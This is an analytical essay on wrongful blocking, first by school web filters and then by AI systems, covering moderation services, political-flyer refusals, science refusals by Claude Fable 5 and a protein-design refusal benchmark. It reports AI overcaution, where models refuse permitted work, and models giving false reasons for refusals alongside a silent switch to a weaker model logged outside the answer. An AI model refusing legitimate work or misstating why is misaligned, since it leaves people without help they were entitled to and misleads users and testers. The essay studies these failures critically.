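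URL Blacklist also did poorly at blocking sexually explicit sites. In a test of 500 such sites, it missed more than 30 percent, while CIPAFilter, a competing product, missed 3.2 percent. CIPAFilter's developer, David Hinkle, found that his software classed only 2.4 percent of the sites in URL Blacklist's "sexuality" list as prohibited by CIPA. Hinkle was judging a rival by his own product's standard, so his exact numbers may be off. But an error rate of about 98 percent for that list is in line with what EFF found for two commercial filters in 2003.

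Camdenton replied that students could ask for any site to be unblocked. It had received around 2,000 requests in five or six years and granted about 80 percent of them. The court was not persuaded, because the request form encouraged students to enter a username based on their real name. Jane Doe said she feared that asking would draw attention and bring more taunting. Even students who asked anonymously could wait up to 24 hours, a delay that students looking for the opposing view didn't face.

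The court also found that the district had intended to discriminate. After two letters from the ACLU, Camdenton had unblocked only the four sites the letters named. A school board member had expressed concern about students reading that it was "okay to be gay".

On February 15, 2012, Judge Nanette Laughrey gave Camdenton 30 days to stop using the filter as it was set up, and barred any replacement that discriminated against sites with a positive view of LGBT people. Her order was a preliminary injunction, issued before a full trial, and its findings of fact would not have bound the court at that trial.

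The court's reasoning protects students less than the result suggests, because the court objected to the district blocking one side of an argument. If Camdenton had excluded the whole subject, supporters and opponents alike, the court said it would have applied a more lenient test that asks whether the choice was reasonable, even though a student looking for help would lose just as much.

### What administrators choose

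By 2024, Rockwood, another Missouri school district about 150 miles from Camdenton, blocked sites in much the same way. Its middle school students couldn't open the website of The Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention for young LGBT people, though one teacher had the group's poster on her classroom wall. They could open sites run by Focus on the Family and the Alliance Defending Freedom, which both oppose LGBT causes. Rockwood's chief information officer told The Markup that he hadn't heard of the Camdenton case.

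To find out what schools were blocking, The Markup asked 26 districts in 14 states for records, in most cases covering the previous 30 days. Fifteen were the districts that had banned the most books in the 2022–23 school year. Reporters chose most of the others because they used a particular filter or because students they had interviewed went there. Ten districts supplied nothing, nine of them citing cybersecurity. Of the 16 that supplied records, only eight listed the addresses their filters had blocked. The results show how much districts differ, but a sample chosen this way can't establish how common a block is nationally.

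Thirteen districts provided the category labels attached to their blocks:

| Label on blocked sites | Districts, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| "Porn" or "nudity" | 13 |
| "Health" or "health sites" | 9 |
| "Sex education" or "abortion" | 8 |
| A category specifically for LGBT sites | 1 |

The counts of eight and nine may overstate what students lost, because the records include staff and guests as well as students. The one district in the last row was Rockwood, where almost 50 blocked sites were labeled "human sexuality" and none of them hosted pornographic images.

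The low number in that row suggests that the campaign against LGBT categories had some lasting effect, or that most administrators don't want to block the subject. Forsyth County, Georgia, had removed books from its school libraries, yet its filter had no LGBT category. Katy, Texas, used the same product as Rockwood. After a student filed a grievance, Katy's school board unblocked "human sexuality" for high schoolers but later refused to unblock The Trevor Project in elementary schools. Students in Katy and Forsyth had very different access, largely because of local officials' decisions.

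The Albuquerque records show how much damage a district's own rules can do. The district gave WIRED logs from January 2022 to August 2023, which recorded nearly 13.6 million blocks. GoGuardian blocked an average of 4,335 requests a day. For less than three months in the summer of 2023, the district mainly used Blocksi instead, which blocked more than 137,000 a day, over 30 times as many. Many of the blocks were ads and spam, and WIRED had to correct its total after publication, so the ratio is a rough guide at best.

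The products and the district's choices both contributed to the difference. More than 57 percent of Blocksi's blocks came from keywords or domains that a district employee had added. One of these keywords, "assault", blocked news articles at least 90 times and seems to have stopped a seventh grader from reading about Pueblo culture on a Native American charity's site. Blocksi's chief executive said he wouldn't recommend using it as a keyword. Blocksi's ready-made categories also kept students from information, as when the district blocked "abortion" and a student couldn't open Planned Parenthood's homepage.

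### What students and teachers report

Filter logs record blocks, but not whether the student needed the page. *Out of Step* (2025), a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, asked about this in the summer of 2024. It covered 1,316 high school students, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents. Among those who knew of a filter at their school, 71 percent of teachers and 68 percent of students said it had blocked students from something they needed for an assignment. Forty-six percent of each group said this had happened at least three times in the past school year.

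The year before, 57 percent of teachers said that filters made assignments harder. The increase to 71 percent may not mean filtering got worse, because the earlier question was about difficulty and the later one was about being blocked at all.

The survey also asked whether schools were more likely to block some subjects than others. The table gives the share who agreed:

| Content about | Teachers | Students | Parents |
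|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive health | 46% | 48% | 43% |
| Sexual orientation | 42% | 51% | 52% |
| Transgender and other gender-expansive students | 36% | 48% | 46% |
| Immigrant students | 24% | 29% | 34% |
| Students of colour | 22% | 29% | 30% |

The order matches what testers have found in the filters themselves, but these responses are impressions. Parents were about as likely as students to say that schools single out LGBT content, though parents rarely see a school's block page. Some may have been repeating what they had read or what their children had told them.

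An earlier survey, CDT's *Off Task* (2023), found that LGBT students were more likely than others to say that filters made assignments hard to complete. This comes closer to showing which people filters affect, as well as which subjects they block, although students who have read about discriminatory filters may also be quicker to notice a block.

### No other device, or nobody safe to ask

A blocked page does less harm when a student can open it elsewhere. Brooke O'Dell, a student in Rockwood, uses her own mobile data to find blocked documents on her phone, then emails them to herself. In The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows*, Aleeza Siddique, a 15-year-old Californian, says she does homework on her own laptop, away from the school's Wi-Fi, whenever she can. An Albuquerque senior whom WIRED called Mateo couldn't take a personal laptop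 to school, so he had to use the filtered internet there.

There is little evidence that students without a phone or computer of their own lose the most, though it seems likely. In CDT's 2023 survey, 62 percent of teachers in high-poverty schools said that filters could make assignments harder, compared with 50 percent in other schools. This may be because poorer students have fewer other devices, or because their schools use stricter filters or rely more on school laptops. In the 2024 survey, 62 percent of students said they had used a workaround and 36 percent said they hadn't. Some of that 36 percent may have had no way around the filter, while others may never have needed one.

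WIRED quotes Tiera Tanksley, who studies youth and technology at UCLA, as saying that students who depend on school devices tend to be poorer and are probably people of colour. Nearly 68 percent of Albuquerque's students received free school meals, which fits her point. Her claim is plausible, but none of these investigations tested it, and WIRED didn't match the blocks to students' incomes or to the technology they had at home.

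There is better evidence that some students are afraid to ask. Jane Doe said so under oath, and several Albuquerque students told WIRED that they wouldn't feel comfortable asking administrators to unblock a site. Many schools also run software that monitors what students do online. In the 2024 survey, 12 percent of students at such schools, and 18 percent of the LGBT students among them, said that monitoring had led to them or another student being outed. Several students could have been describing the same incident, so these figures aren't rates of outing, but they do show that the fear has some basis. A student who owns few devices and has nobody safe to ask could also be afraid to use a parent's computer, which would leave even fewer ways to reach a blocked site.

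None of these studies followed students to see whether they found the blocked information elsewhere, or whether their health suffered when they didn't. Anne Russey, a therapist and mother in Katy, told The Markup that her biggest fear was losing a student because of the filter. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but these studies weren't designed to detect it.

### The case for filters

Schools that want the federal subsidy have to filter, and they can't check the web by hand. Harris said hundreds of thousands of new sites appear every day. Scott Hansen, the technology chief in Manatee County, Florida, remembers the early filters as "terrible" but says the leading ones now categorise sites well and few teachers ask him to unblock anything. Few requests could also mean that teachers have given up, as The Markup heard in some of its interviews.

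About four in five parents and students in the 2024 survey wanted schools to block explicit content, the original purpose of filters. In *Parents’ Survey*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Chestnut (2025) recommends turning filters on for children's devices but warns that children can get around them.

Parents are more divided about LGBT content. Thirty-two percent thought schools should block it, compared with 17 percent of students, and 28 percent of teachers said their school blocked it. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025), the written report on the survey, states that schools generally block such material more than either parents or students think appropriate. The survey's figures support this for students but not for parents.

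In Camdenton, all 13 residents who spoke at a public meeting backed the district. One parent argued that showing children this material outside the family usurped parents' authority. It is reasonable for parents to want to decide this for their own child, but blocking the material for a whole school also overrules parents who want their children to have access. Few parents on either side are consulted, and only 15 percent said that their child's school had asked what it should filter.

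The low error rates at mild settings are the best argument for filters, but they also weaken the case for blocking LGBT sites. Five products built to comply with CIPA left all 41 of PFLAG's sites open. Rockwood could unblock the "human sexuality" category and still block pornography, which is a separate category.

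## Who is refused by AI systems

AI systems wrongly block some of the same subjects that web filters did, and some new ones. The evidence is much better for some groups than for others. Researchers have often tested text about gay people and about racial and religious groups, and professional testers have measured how one model handled science and security questions. Few people have counted refusals of questions about sexual health.

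Nearly all these tests vary the topic of a request but not the sender. They can show that a system flags the word "gay" too readily, but they can't show how often it refuses gay users, who also ask about many other topics.

### Text that names a group

Several companies sell services that score text for hate, violence and other harms. Websites run them on comments, and AI developers can run them on their models' inputs and outputs. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five of these services with about five million queries in 2024. The services came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that makes Perspective.

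The services tended to flag acceptable text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBT people, and Google's performed worst overall. In one collection of 200 hateful and 200 acceptable texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the acceptable ones.

The results depended heavily on the test material. Perspective's overblocking rate was 3.3 percent on a collection of long online comments and 42.3 percent on a collection of short, blunt posts. Some posts were also wrongly labeled acceptable. When the researchers read a sample of the posts counted as wrongly flagged, they judged about one in ten of those flagged by OpenAI to be hateful.

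Of the short posts that used a neutral word for a minority group, human labellers had marked 85 percent as hate speech. A classifier trained on posts like these can learn to treat the group's name itself as a sign of hate, which may explain these errors.

Twitch, a live-streaming site, lets streamers filter their chat with a tool called AutoMod. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod on private streams, using messages from four research collections. At their strictest settings, its discrimination filters flagged 22 percent of the hateful messages and about 16 percent of the acceptable ones. A filter that flagged messages at random would flag the same share of each, so AutoMod did only slightly better than chance. It might do better on ordinary chat, since one collection consisted of messages written to fool such filters.

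The researchers also had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences using 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of these sentences at a middling setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest. Twitch's guidelines allow such uses, so this is overblocking by the company's own rule. But the test used only 20 phrases, all picked for their sensitivity, so it shows little about how much acceptable chat AutoMod blocks overall.

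Slurs that a community has reclaimed are harder still, because the same word can express pride or contempt. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested Perspective and eight newer systems on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, that members of the affected communities had labelled. No system reliably matched the labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black speakers. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The sample is too small to give precise error rates, but the results suggest that a clearer written rule won't fix this kind of mistake.

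### The same sentence with a different group

A system may flag more text about one group because of the group's name, or because the test texts about that group are more violent, ruder or closer to hate speech. For example, in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) divided each group's overblocking rate by the rate for the whole test collection. A result of 2 means that a system wrongly flagged text about that group at twice the rate for the whole collection.

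In a collection made up mostly of film and television summaries, men had the worst result of any group from OpenAI's moderation service, at 5.05. Claude, used as a moderator, wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable texts about men. These results are weak evidence that AI companies silence men, because many of the wrongly flagged summaries described shootings and other violence that the film's age rating allowed. Also, nearly half the texts about men came from a set that OpenAI had built to test moderation, compared with 13 percent of the texts about women.

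Matched pairs deal with this problem. A tester writes two sentences that are identical except for the group they name, so that any difference in the result must come from the name. Proebsting and colleagues used an existing set of short phrases built this way:

| Group named | OpenAI, mixed texts | OpenAI, matched phrases | Claude, matched phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5.05 | 0.0 | 1.91 |
| LGBT people | not the worst group | 3.59 | 0.7 |
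| White people | not the worst group | 0.0 | 5.15 |

When test phrases differed only in the group they named, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged none of the phrases about men and wrongly flagged those about LGBT people most often. Claude, by contrast, wrongly flagged phrases about white people most often. These systems are now old, but their different error patterns are a reason to test each product separately instead of assuming they all share one bias.

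Hartmann and colleagues also swapped group names in about 35,000 pairs of sentences. Words for LGBT people raised the hate score in every service and both sets of sentences. For "gay", the average increase was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to take a sentence from 0.3 to above a cut-off of 0.5. Google's service, which had wrongly flagged a lot of text about Muslims, showed no large bias when only the name changed. The researchers suspected that it was reacting to other words in those texts, such as "Islam". A Muslim writer would lose the post either way, so matched pairs help to find the cause of overblocking but can understate its extent.

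Matched pairs work only when a tester can swap the name without changing the sense. For other collections, a tester can adjust the totals. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, did this in an audit of 21 models that anyone can download. Their method works out what each group's refusal rate would be if every group had the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts:

Adjusted refusal rate = (refusal rate on the group's harmless prompts × harmless share of all prompts) + (refusal rate on the group's harmful prompts × harmful share of all prompts)

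Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of harmless prompts and 60 percent of harmful ones, whichever group they mention. Two groups have equal numbers of prompts, but the harmful share differs:

| Group | Harmful prompts | Raw refusal rate | Adjusted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% | 27.5% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 27.5% |

The raw gap of 15 points disappears after adjustment because it came entirely from the choice of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas report the difference between each group's raw and adjusted rates, which measures how much the mix of prompts distorted the raw figure. To find out whether a model treats groups differently, a reader needs to compare their adjusted rates.

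The adjustment changed the figures in the published table for the main collection by about one percentage point at most, because most groups had nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Real differences between groups remained after the adjustment. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 8.6 percent of all harmless prompts but 16.3 percent of the harmless ones about Jewish people. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

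Such refusals don't necessarily make a model safer. Across the 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful answers. OR-Bench found a strong trade-off, but it compared refusals of harmless prompts with refusals of harmful ones, whereas this audit also counted a harmless reply to a harmful prompt as safe. The audit's measure of harmful answers is less reliable than its measure of refusals, because the two judge models' labels matched closely for refusals but poorly for harmful answers.

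Neither method rules out every other explanation. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer an abortion survey in the role of 627 different women. It refused 8.1 percent of the time for white personas and 75 percent for those whose race was "Other". Age, rather than racial bias, could account for part of this gap if the "Other" personas were younger, because some refusals mentioned that the prompt involved a minor. The "Other" group also can't have been large, because the model refused only 52 to 64 personas in each run.

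### Questions about sexual and reproductive health

Web filters blocked sexual health pages more often than almost any other acceptable content, so sexual health is an obvious subject to test in AI systems, but few such tests exist. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, a study of Claude Fable 5, notes that published refusal rates in medicine come almost entirely from exam questions. It cites a test in which one model declined 102 of 250 neurosurgery questions with images, while another attempted all of them. That result shows how much models can differ, but it gives little indication of how they handle questions about contraception.

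Most research on AI and sexual health has measured the quality of answers rather than refusals. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) covers 14,000 questions in Nepali from more than 9,000 people. Experts judged 35.1 percent of the answers to be accurate, adequate and free of major problems with usability or safety. An inadequate answer could be a partial refusal or just a bad answer, so this figure can't be used to calculate a refusal rate.

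Some evidence is encouraging. In *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information*, four chatbots all answered questions about sex after prostate cancer from a fictional patient who had sex with men, and they discussed same-sex practices. A strict school filter might well have blocked a page on the same subject. But the study used only one persona and a handful of prompts, and AI Watchman, the tracking system described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), found refusals on medication abortion.

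Interviews with current chatbot users can't fully show who is refused. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports on 18 women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, including one in Texas, where abortion is banned. Some complained that the answers were too generic. All of them were already using chatbots for this purpose, so anyone who had given up after a refusal was unlikely to be in the sample.

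### Criticism of governments

The best recent study of refusals by subject is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The Board tested ten models from six companies, asking each for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

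On average the models refused 14 percent of requests about the freer places and 34 percent of requests about the restrictive ones. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
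| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, but produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. One refusal stated that the model couldn't make a flyer about any political leader for use in a protest. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, and the Trump and Charles flyers show that Claude wasn't following this rule.

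Local law doesn't fully explain the pattern. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every requested flyer about Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The Board couldn't determine the cause, which might be the training data, deliberate rules or both.

A flyer criticising the Thai king could put the person carrying it in prison, which is one defence of these refusals. That risk is a reason to warn the user, and perhaps a reason for caution if the user is in Thailand. But the researchers sent their requests from Australia, where a Thai exile would have faced the same refusal, while a British republican would usually have got a flyer.

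The study used only two kinds of request for this comparison. Each model's rate for one country is based on eight prompts, asked five times each, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers also used programming interfaces and switched off the cloud providers' extra filters. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that chat websites moderate more strictly than programming interfaces, so ordinary users may meet more refusals than the study recorded. The gap between the two groups of countries is harder to dismiss, because the prompts differed only in the country and the target. When the researchers asked for opinions instead, the models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups.

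### Scientists, security workers and testers

The few people who complained about Fable 5, including security professionals and the genomics programmer Rob Patro, had good reason to be annoyed, and independent tests suggest that the problem was much wider. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the launch version refused nearly 100 percent of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. It refused 9 percent of the questions Vals AI ran from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, recorded a fallback on about 8 percent of the tasks in its overall index, mostly on science questions.

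These benchmark questions are harder than the ones most people ask, and the biology questions differ from what a biologist asks at work. But a refusal rate near 100 percent leaves little doubt that biologists were refused too. The people who lost out were mainly those who happened to work in the blocked subjects, just as a teenager lost out when a school blocked "sex education".

Anthropic's August update sharply reduced biology fallbacks but did not eliminate them. The company still said on its help page that it did not recommend Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development, and that security users should expect high fallback rates. The update reached Anthropic's own products first, so customers using the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

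Safeguards also affected the people testing the model. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, they interrupted about 35 percent of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. The coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, didn't run its verified evaluation because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation wouldn't hand over its private questions.

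### Why one refusal can stop a whole run

A person who gets a refusal can reword the question, but an automated research pipeline, in which a program feeds each of a model's answers into the next step, may have nobody watching. When the model refuses and the developer hasn't set up a fallback, Anthropic's API returns a response with the code for success and a note that the model stopped. A program that checks only for error codes could treat the missing answer as a finished step. A more careful program would halt, delaying everything that depends on that step.

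Long runs make even a low overblocking rate expensive. If each step has a chance f of a wrongful block, and the blocks are independent, then:

Chance of at least one wrongful block in n steps = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each step has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted, a 50-step run has a 39 percent chance of at least one interruption, and a 200-step run has an 87 percent chance. At 0.1 percent per step, the 200-step run still has an 18 percent chance.

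Real blocks aren't independent. A safeguard that reads the whole conversation may react to the same file at every step, so some runs would fail repeatedly while others never failed. A virologist's pipeline might never finish even though pipelines did well on average.

### What different blocks cost

An outright refusal is at least obvious, so the user knows to look for help elsewhere. It does a lot of harm when the user has no good alternative or takes the refusal to mean that the question was shameful.

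A weaker answer is usually better than none if it is clearly labeled as weaker, but without the label it can be worse than a refusal because the user has no reason to check it. For example, a laboratory might use a model to classify 1,000 papers while a safeguard silently passes 350 of them to a weaker model. The results would then come from two models with different error rates. If the diverted papers were mostly about viruses, the difference in error rates could be mistaken for a finding about virology.

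Delay harms some users more than others. Someone responding to a break-in on a company's network can't wait a day for an answer the way a student can. Blocks can also cost users money. If a safeguard interrupts a Fable 5 answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the part already written and separately for the weaker model's reply.

Having to prove who one is costs time and privacy. It can also solve the other problems, at least for people who pass.

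### Access for verified users

Verified access means a developer loosens its safeguards for people or organisations it has checked. The case for it is strong where a request looks the same whether it comes from a thief or a professional. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets people with a legitimate defensive purpose apply for fewer restrictions on its Opus models, and its Life Sciences Verification Program extends the idea to biology. Organisations can also apply for Mythos 5.2.

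Checks of this kind suit a hospital, a university laboratory or an established security firm better than they suit other people. An independent researcher who finds software flaws in the evenings may have no employer to vouch for them. A student may finish the project they need the model for before their application goes through. A small laboratory in a country that the developer's staff know little about may find it harder to show that it is genuine. These are inferences from how such schemes work, not findings about failed applications to Anthropic's scheme.

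Governments can also narrow who qualifies for access, as the June export order did by excluding all foreign nationals. A verification scheme that recorded users' nationality would make a similar order easier to carry out, and could let American users avoid a shutdown while foreign scientists lost access.

Some people won't apply for verification even if they would pass. Camdenton's students could ask for a site to be unblocked, but Jane Doe was afraid to. Someone asking about abortion in Texas, or a Thai exile who wants a protest flyer, may be just as reluctant to give their name. Verification also does little for a patient who has a single question about a virus and no profession or institution to vouch for them. To serve these users, the developer has to make the public version more accurate.

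## Testing the same requests again after each change

To find out whether a public model has become more accurate, a tester has to compare it with an earlier version. The tester should put the same set of requests, called a fixed panel, to both versions, so that any change in the answers can't be due to a change in the requests. The share of traffic that a company blocks can't settle the question, because it also changes when people start asking about different things.

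Testing the same requests again also shows which ones the model started or stopped refusing. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 500 harmless requests and its successor refuses 30. The successor may have refused the same 20 and ten more, or it may have refused 25 new ones and allowed 15 that the old version refused. A tester who used the same 500 requests both times can read the 25 newly refused requests and see whether they share a subject.

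One test at release isn't enough. *GardenBench* (2026), which describes a daily test of language models, points out that developers' reports on new models go out of date because developers change the models after release. Benjamin Edelman retested sites blocked by web filters because the filters changed too. Most audits of AI systems still happen only once.

### Protein design on three versions of Claude Opus

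In May 2026, *RefusalBench* compared 19 models on 141 prompts about designing and analysing proteins. The prompts come in 47 sets of three, and each set repeats one task with different targets. In one set, the model has to plan a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, then to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin under strict US controls.

The researchers used a written rule to sort the targets into three tiers. Human proteins without biosecurity warnings in a public database were benign. Proteins from dangerous germs, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, were borderline. Toxins and proteins from the most tightly controlled organisms were dual-use. The researchers fixed the wording before testing any model and checked that prompts in the three tiers were about the same length. They ran each prompt five times and had three other models judge the answers.

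The 19 models included three successive versions of Claude Opus:

| Share refused | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

Youden's J is the dual-use rate minus the benign rate, so for Opus 4.6 it is 1.000 − 0.333 = 0.667. It fell by about two thirds in the next version, entirely because the benign rate rose.

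Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and it answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. A prompt counted as refused if the model refused it in most of its runs. Of the 23 prompts, 21 were benign and two were borderline. (The paper's discussion describes all 23 as benign, but its results list 21.) Eight of the 21 asked for a protein that binds to a human target and five asked for an entirely new protein, which are both ordinary tasks in drug research.

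### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether a difference between two versions could be chance when both have answered the same prompts. It ignores every pair of answers in which both versions refused or both complied, because those pairs reveal nothing about a change. The rest go into a formula:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the newer version refused, and c is the number in which only the older one did. If the two versions were equally strict, each disagreement would have an even chance of going either way, so b and c would usually be close, and a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

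Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, *RefusalBench* found three disagreements in each direction, so the formula gives zero. The two versions had the same average and made nearly all the same decisions. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, b was 112 and c was 1, which gives 111² ÷ 113, or about 109. *RefusalBench* reports 107 because it applies a standard correction that slightly lowers the result.

The 112 disagreements count each run separately, but five runs of one prompt usually come out alike, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Counting each prompt once leaves 23 disagreements, and Opus 4.7 was stricter in all of them. If each were an independent coin toss, the chance of all 23 going the same way would be about 1 in 4 million. The prompts aren't fully independent, though, since many share a template and one changed rule could have affected a whole group. The test is strong evidence that Opus 4.7 was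 stricter on these prompts, but it can't show how many rules changed or whether the change was justified.

### What the protein test leaves open

*RefusalBench* describes the change as a loss of calibration with no gain in safety. The loss of calibration is well supported, but the lack of a safety gain is less certain because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so its score had no room to improve. Anthropic may have wanted better protection against jailbreaks, which the researchers didn't test.

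Youden's J also depends on which requests count as harmful. The dual-use prompts still described legitimate research, so refusing all of them could itself be overblocking, yet J counts it as success. The researchers therefore also calculated J using 15 prompts that openly sought to make something more harmful and that any model should refuse:

| Model | All prompts refused | J, dual-use prompts | J, openly harmful prompts |
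|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 0.038 | 0.085 |

Gemini's score is poor on one measure and excellent on the other because it refused openly harmful prompts but helped with most of the dual-use ones. The fairer score depends on whether a model should refuse dual-use research. The drop between the two Claude versions is the same on both measures. Kimi refused more than any other model, but it also refused 91.5 percent of the benign prompts, so its refusals are a poor indicator of risk.

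The panel has only 47 benign prompts, all about proteins, so each one shifts the refusal rate by about two percentage points. Someone asking Opus 4.7 to explain a blood test might have noticed no change. Each prompt was labelled benign according to its target, regardless of what the designed protein would do to that target, and no expert judged whether each refusal was warranted. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had met such refusals in their own work, which gave them a reason to look for the problem.

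The tests also covered everything between the request and the answer, including any filters Anthropic runs around the model. Of 2,223 refusals by four Anthropic models, 2,218 had the same recorded reason, which suggests a filter with a few standard replies. The extra refusals may therefore come from a stricter classifier attached to Opus 4.7 rather than a change in the model's own willingness to help. A biologist is refused either way, but an engineer fixing the problem would need to know whether to change the classifier or the model.

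All three versions were tested in May 2026, so the comparison covers the safeguards each one had then, which may differ from those it had at release. The result covers one change in one product line. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and the Fable series, which may be stricter or looser than Opus 4.7.

### Wikipedia pages for a model to repeat

AI Watchman, the tracking system described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, covered far more subjects and tested the same systems several times in the summer of 2025. The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched these 421 topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and saved one version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results.

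Every two weeks, the system sent each Wikipedia page to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to the Chinese model DeepSeek, with the words "repeat after me:" before the text. An ordinary question about abortion could produce a different answer each time, and some answers would be more likely to set off a filter than others. Asking a model to repeat a page fixes the content of the answer as well as the question. The researchers chose Wikipedia because its tone is neutral, so a refusal is probably due to the subject. They also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week, without the instruction.

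Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. The published counts by date show how each system changed. The table uses only complete rounds, which had 3,774 entries because some pages belonged to more than one topic:

| System | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 12 (July 2024) | 90 (September 2025) |
| GPT-4.1 | 183 (August 26, 2025) | 194 (September 1, 2025) |
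| GPT-5 | 29 (August 15, 2025) | 44 (September 2, 2025) |
| DeepSeek, English | 98 (June 30, 2025) | 96 (August 14, 2025) |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 104 (July 14, 2025) | 103 (August 10, 2025) |

OpenAI's moderation endpoint shows the clearest growth in flagging. The version that replaced the 2024 one flagged more than seven times as many of the same entries. OpenAI added categories for illegal acts in that period, but they can't explain most of the rise, because about four fifths of the flagged content fell under violence, an existing category. One flagged page covered Joe Biden's family and mentioned the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. This was probably overblocking by OpenAI's own standard, because its description of the endpoint treats neutral accounts of violence as acceptable.

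### Refusals over length

The "repeat after me" request can produce refusals that have little to do with the text's subject. In the first round, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals cited the length of the text. From mid-August, the researchers cut pages refused for length to their first 19,000 characters and tried again, but some still drew refusals citing length.

Length was the reason for 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals but only 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. Excluding those refusals lowers GPT-4.1's overall refusal rate from 3.9 to about 1.2 percent, and GPT-5's from 1.2 to about 1.1 percent. With the 5.1 percent rate from its September round, GPT-4.1 would still fall to about 1.6 percent. Most of the apparent improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may therefore come from GPT-5 refusing fewer requests to copy out long texts.

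Discarding these refusals could also be a mistake, because the stated reason isn't always the real one. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China as too long and complex, and called it "sensitive" in the same reply. It had repeated a longer page in more than 380 cases in the data.

In other refusals, the model cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying, or said the events were too recent for it to check. It failed to do what the user asked in these cases, but they don't show that a harm category has grown. Measuring that growth requires counting refusals separately by stated reason and allowing for some of those reasons being false.

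AI Watchman also counted only explicit refusals. DeepSeek sometimes replaced a text about Taiwan with a statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, and GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or removed graphic passages. A model that switched from refusing to rewriting would therefore seem to have improved. The results also may not reflect ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia, and a model that won't copy out a page on abortion may still answer a question about it.

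### Sudden changes on Israel and abortion

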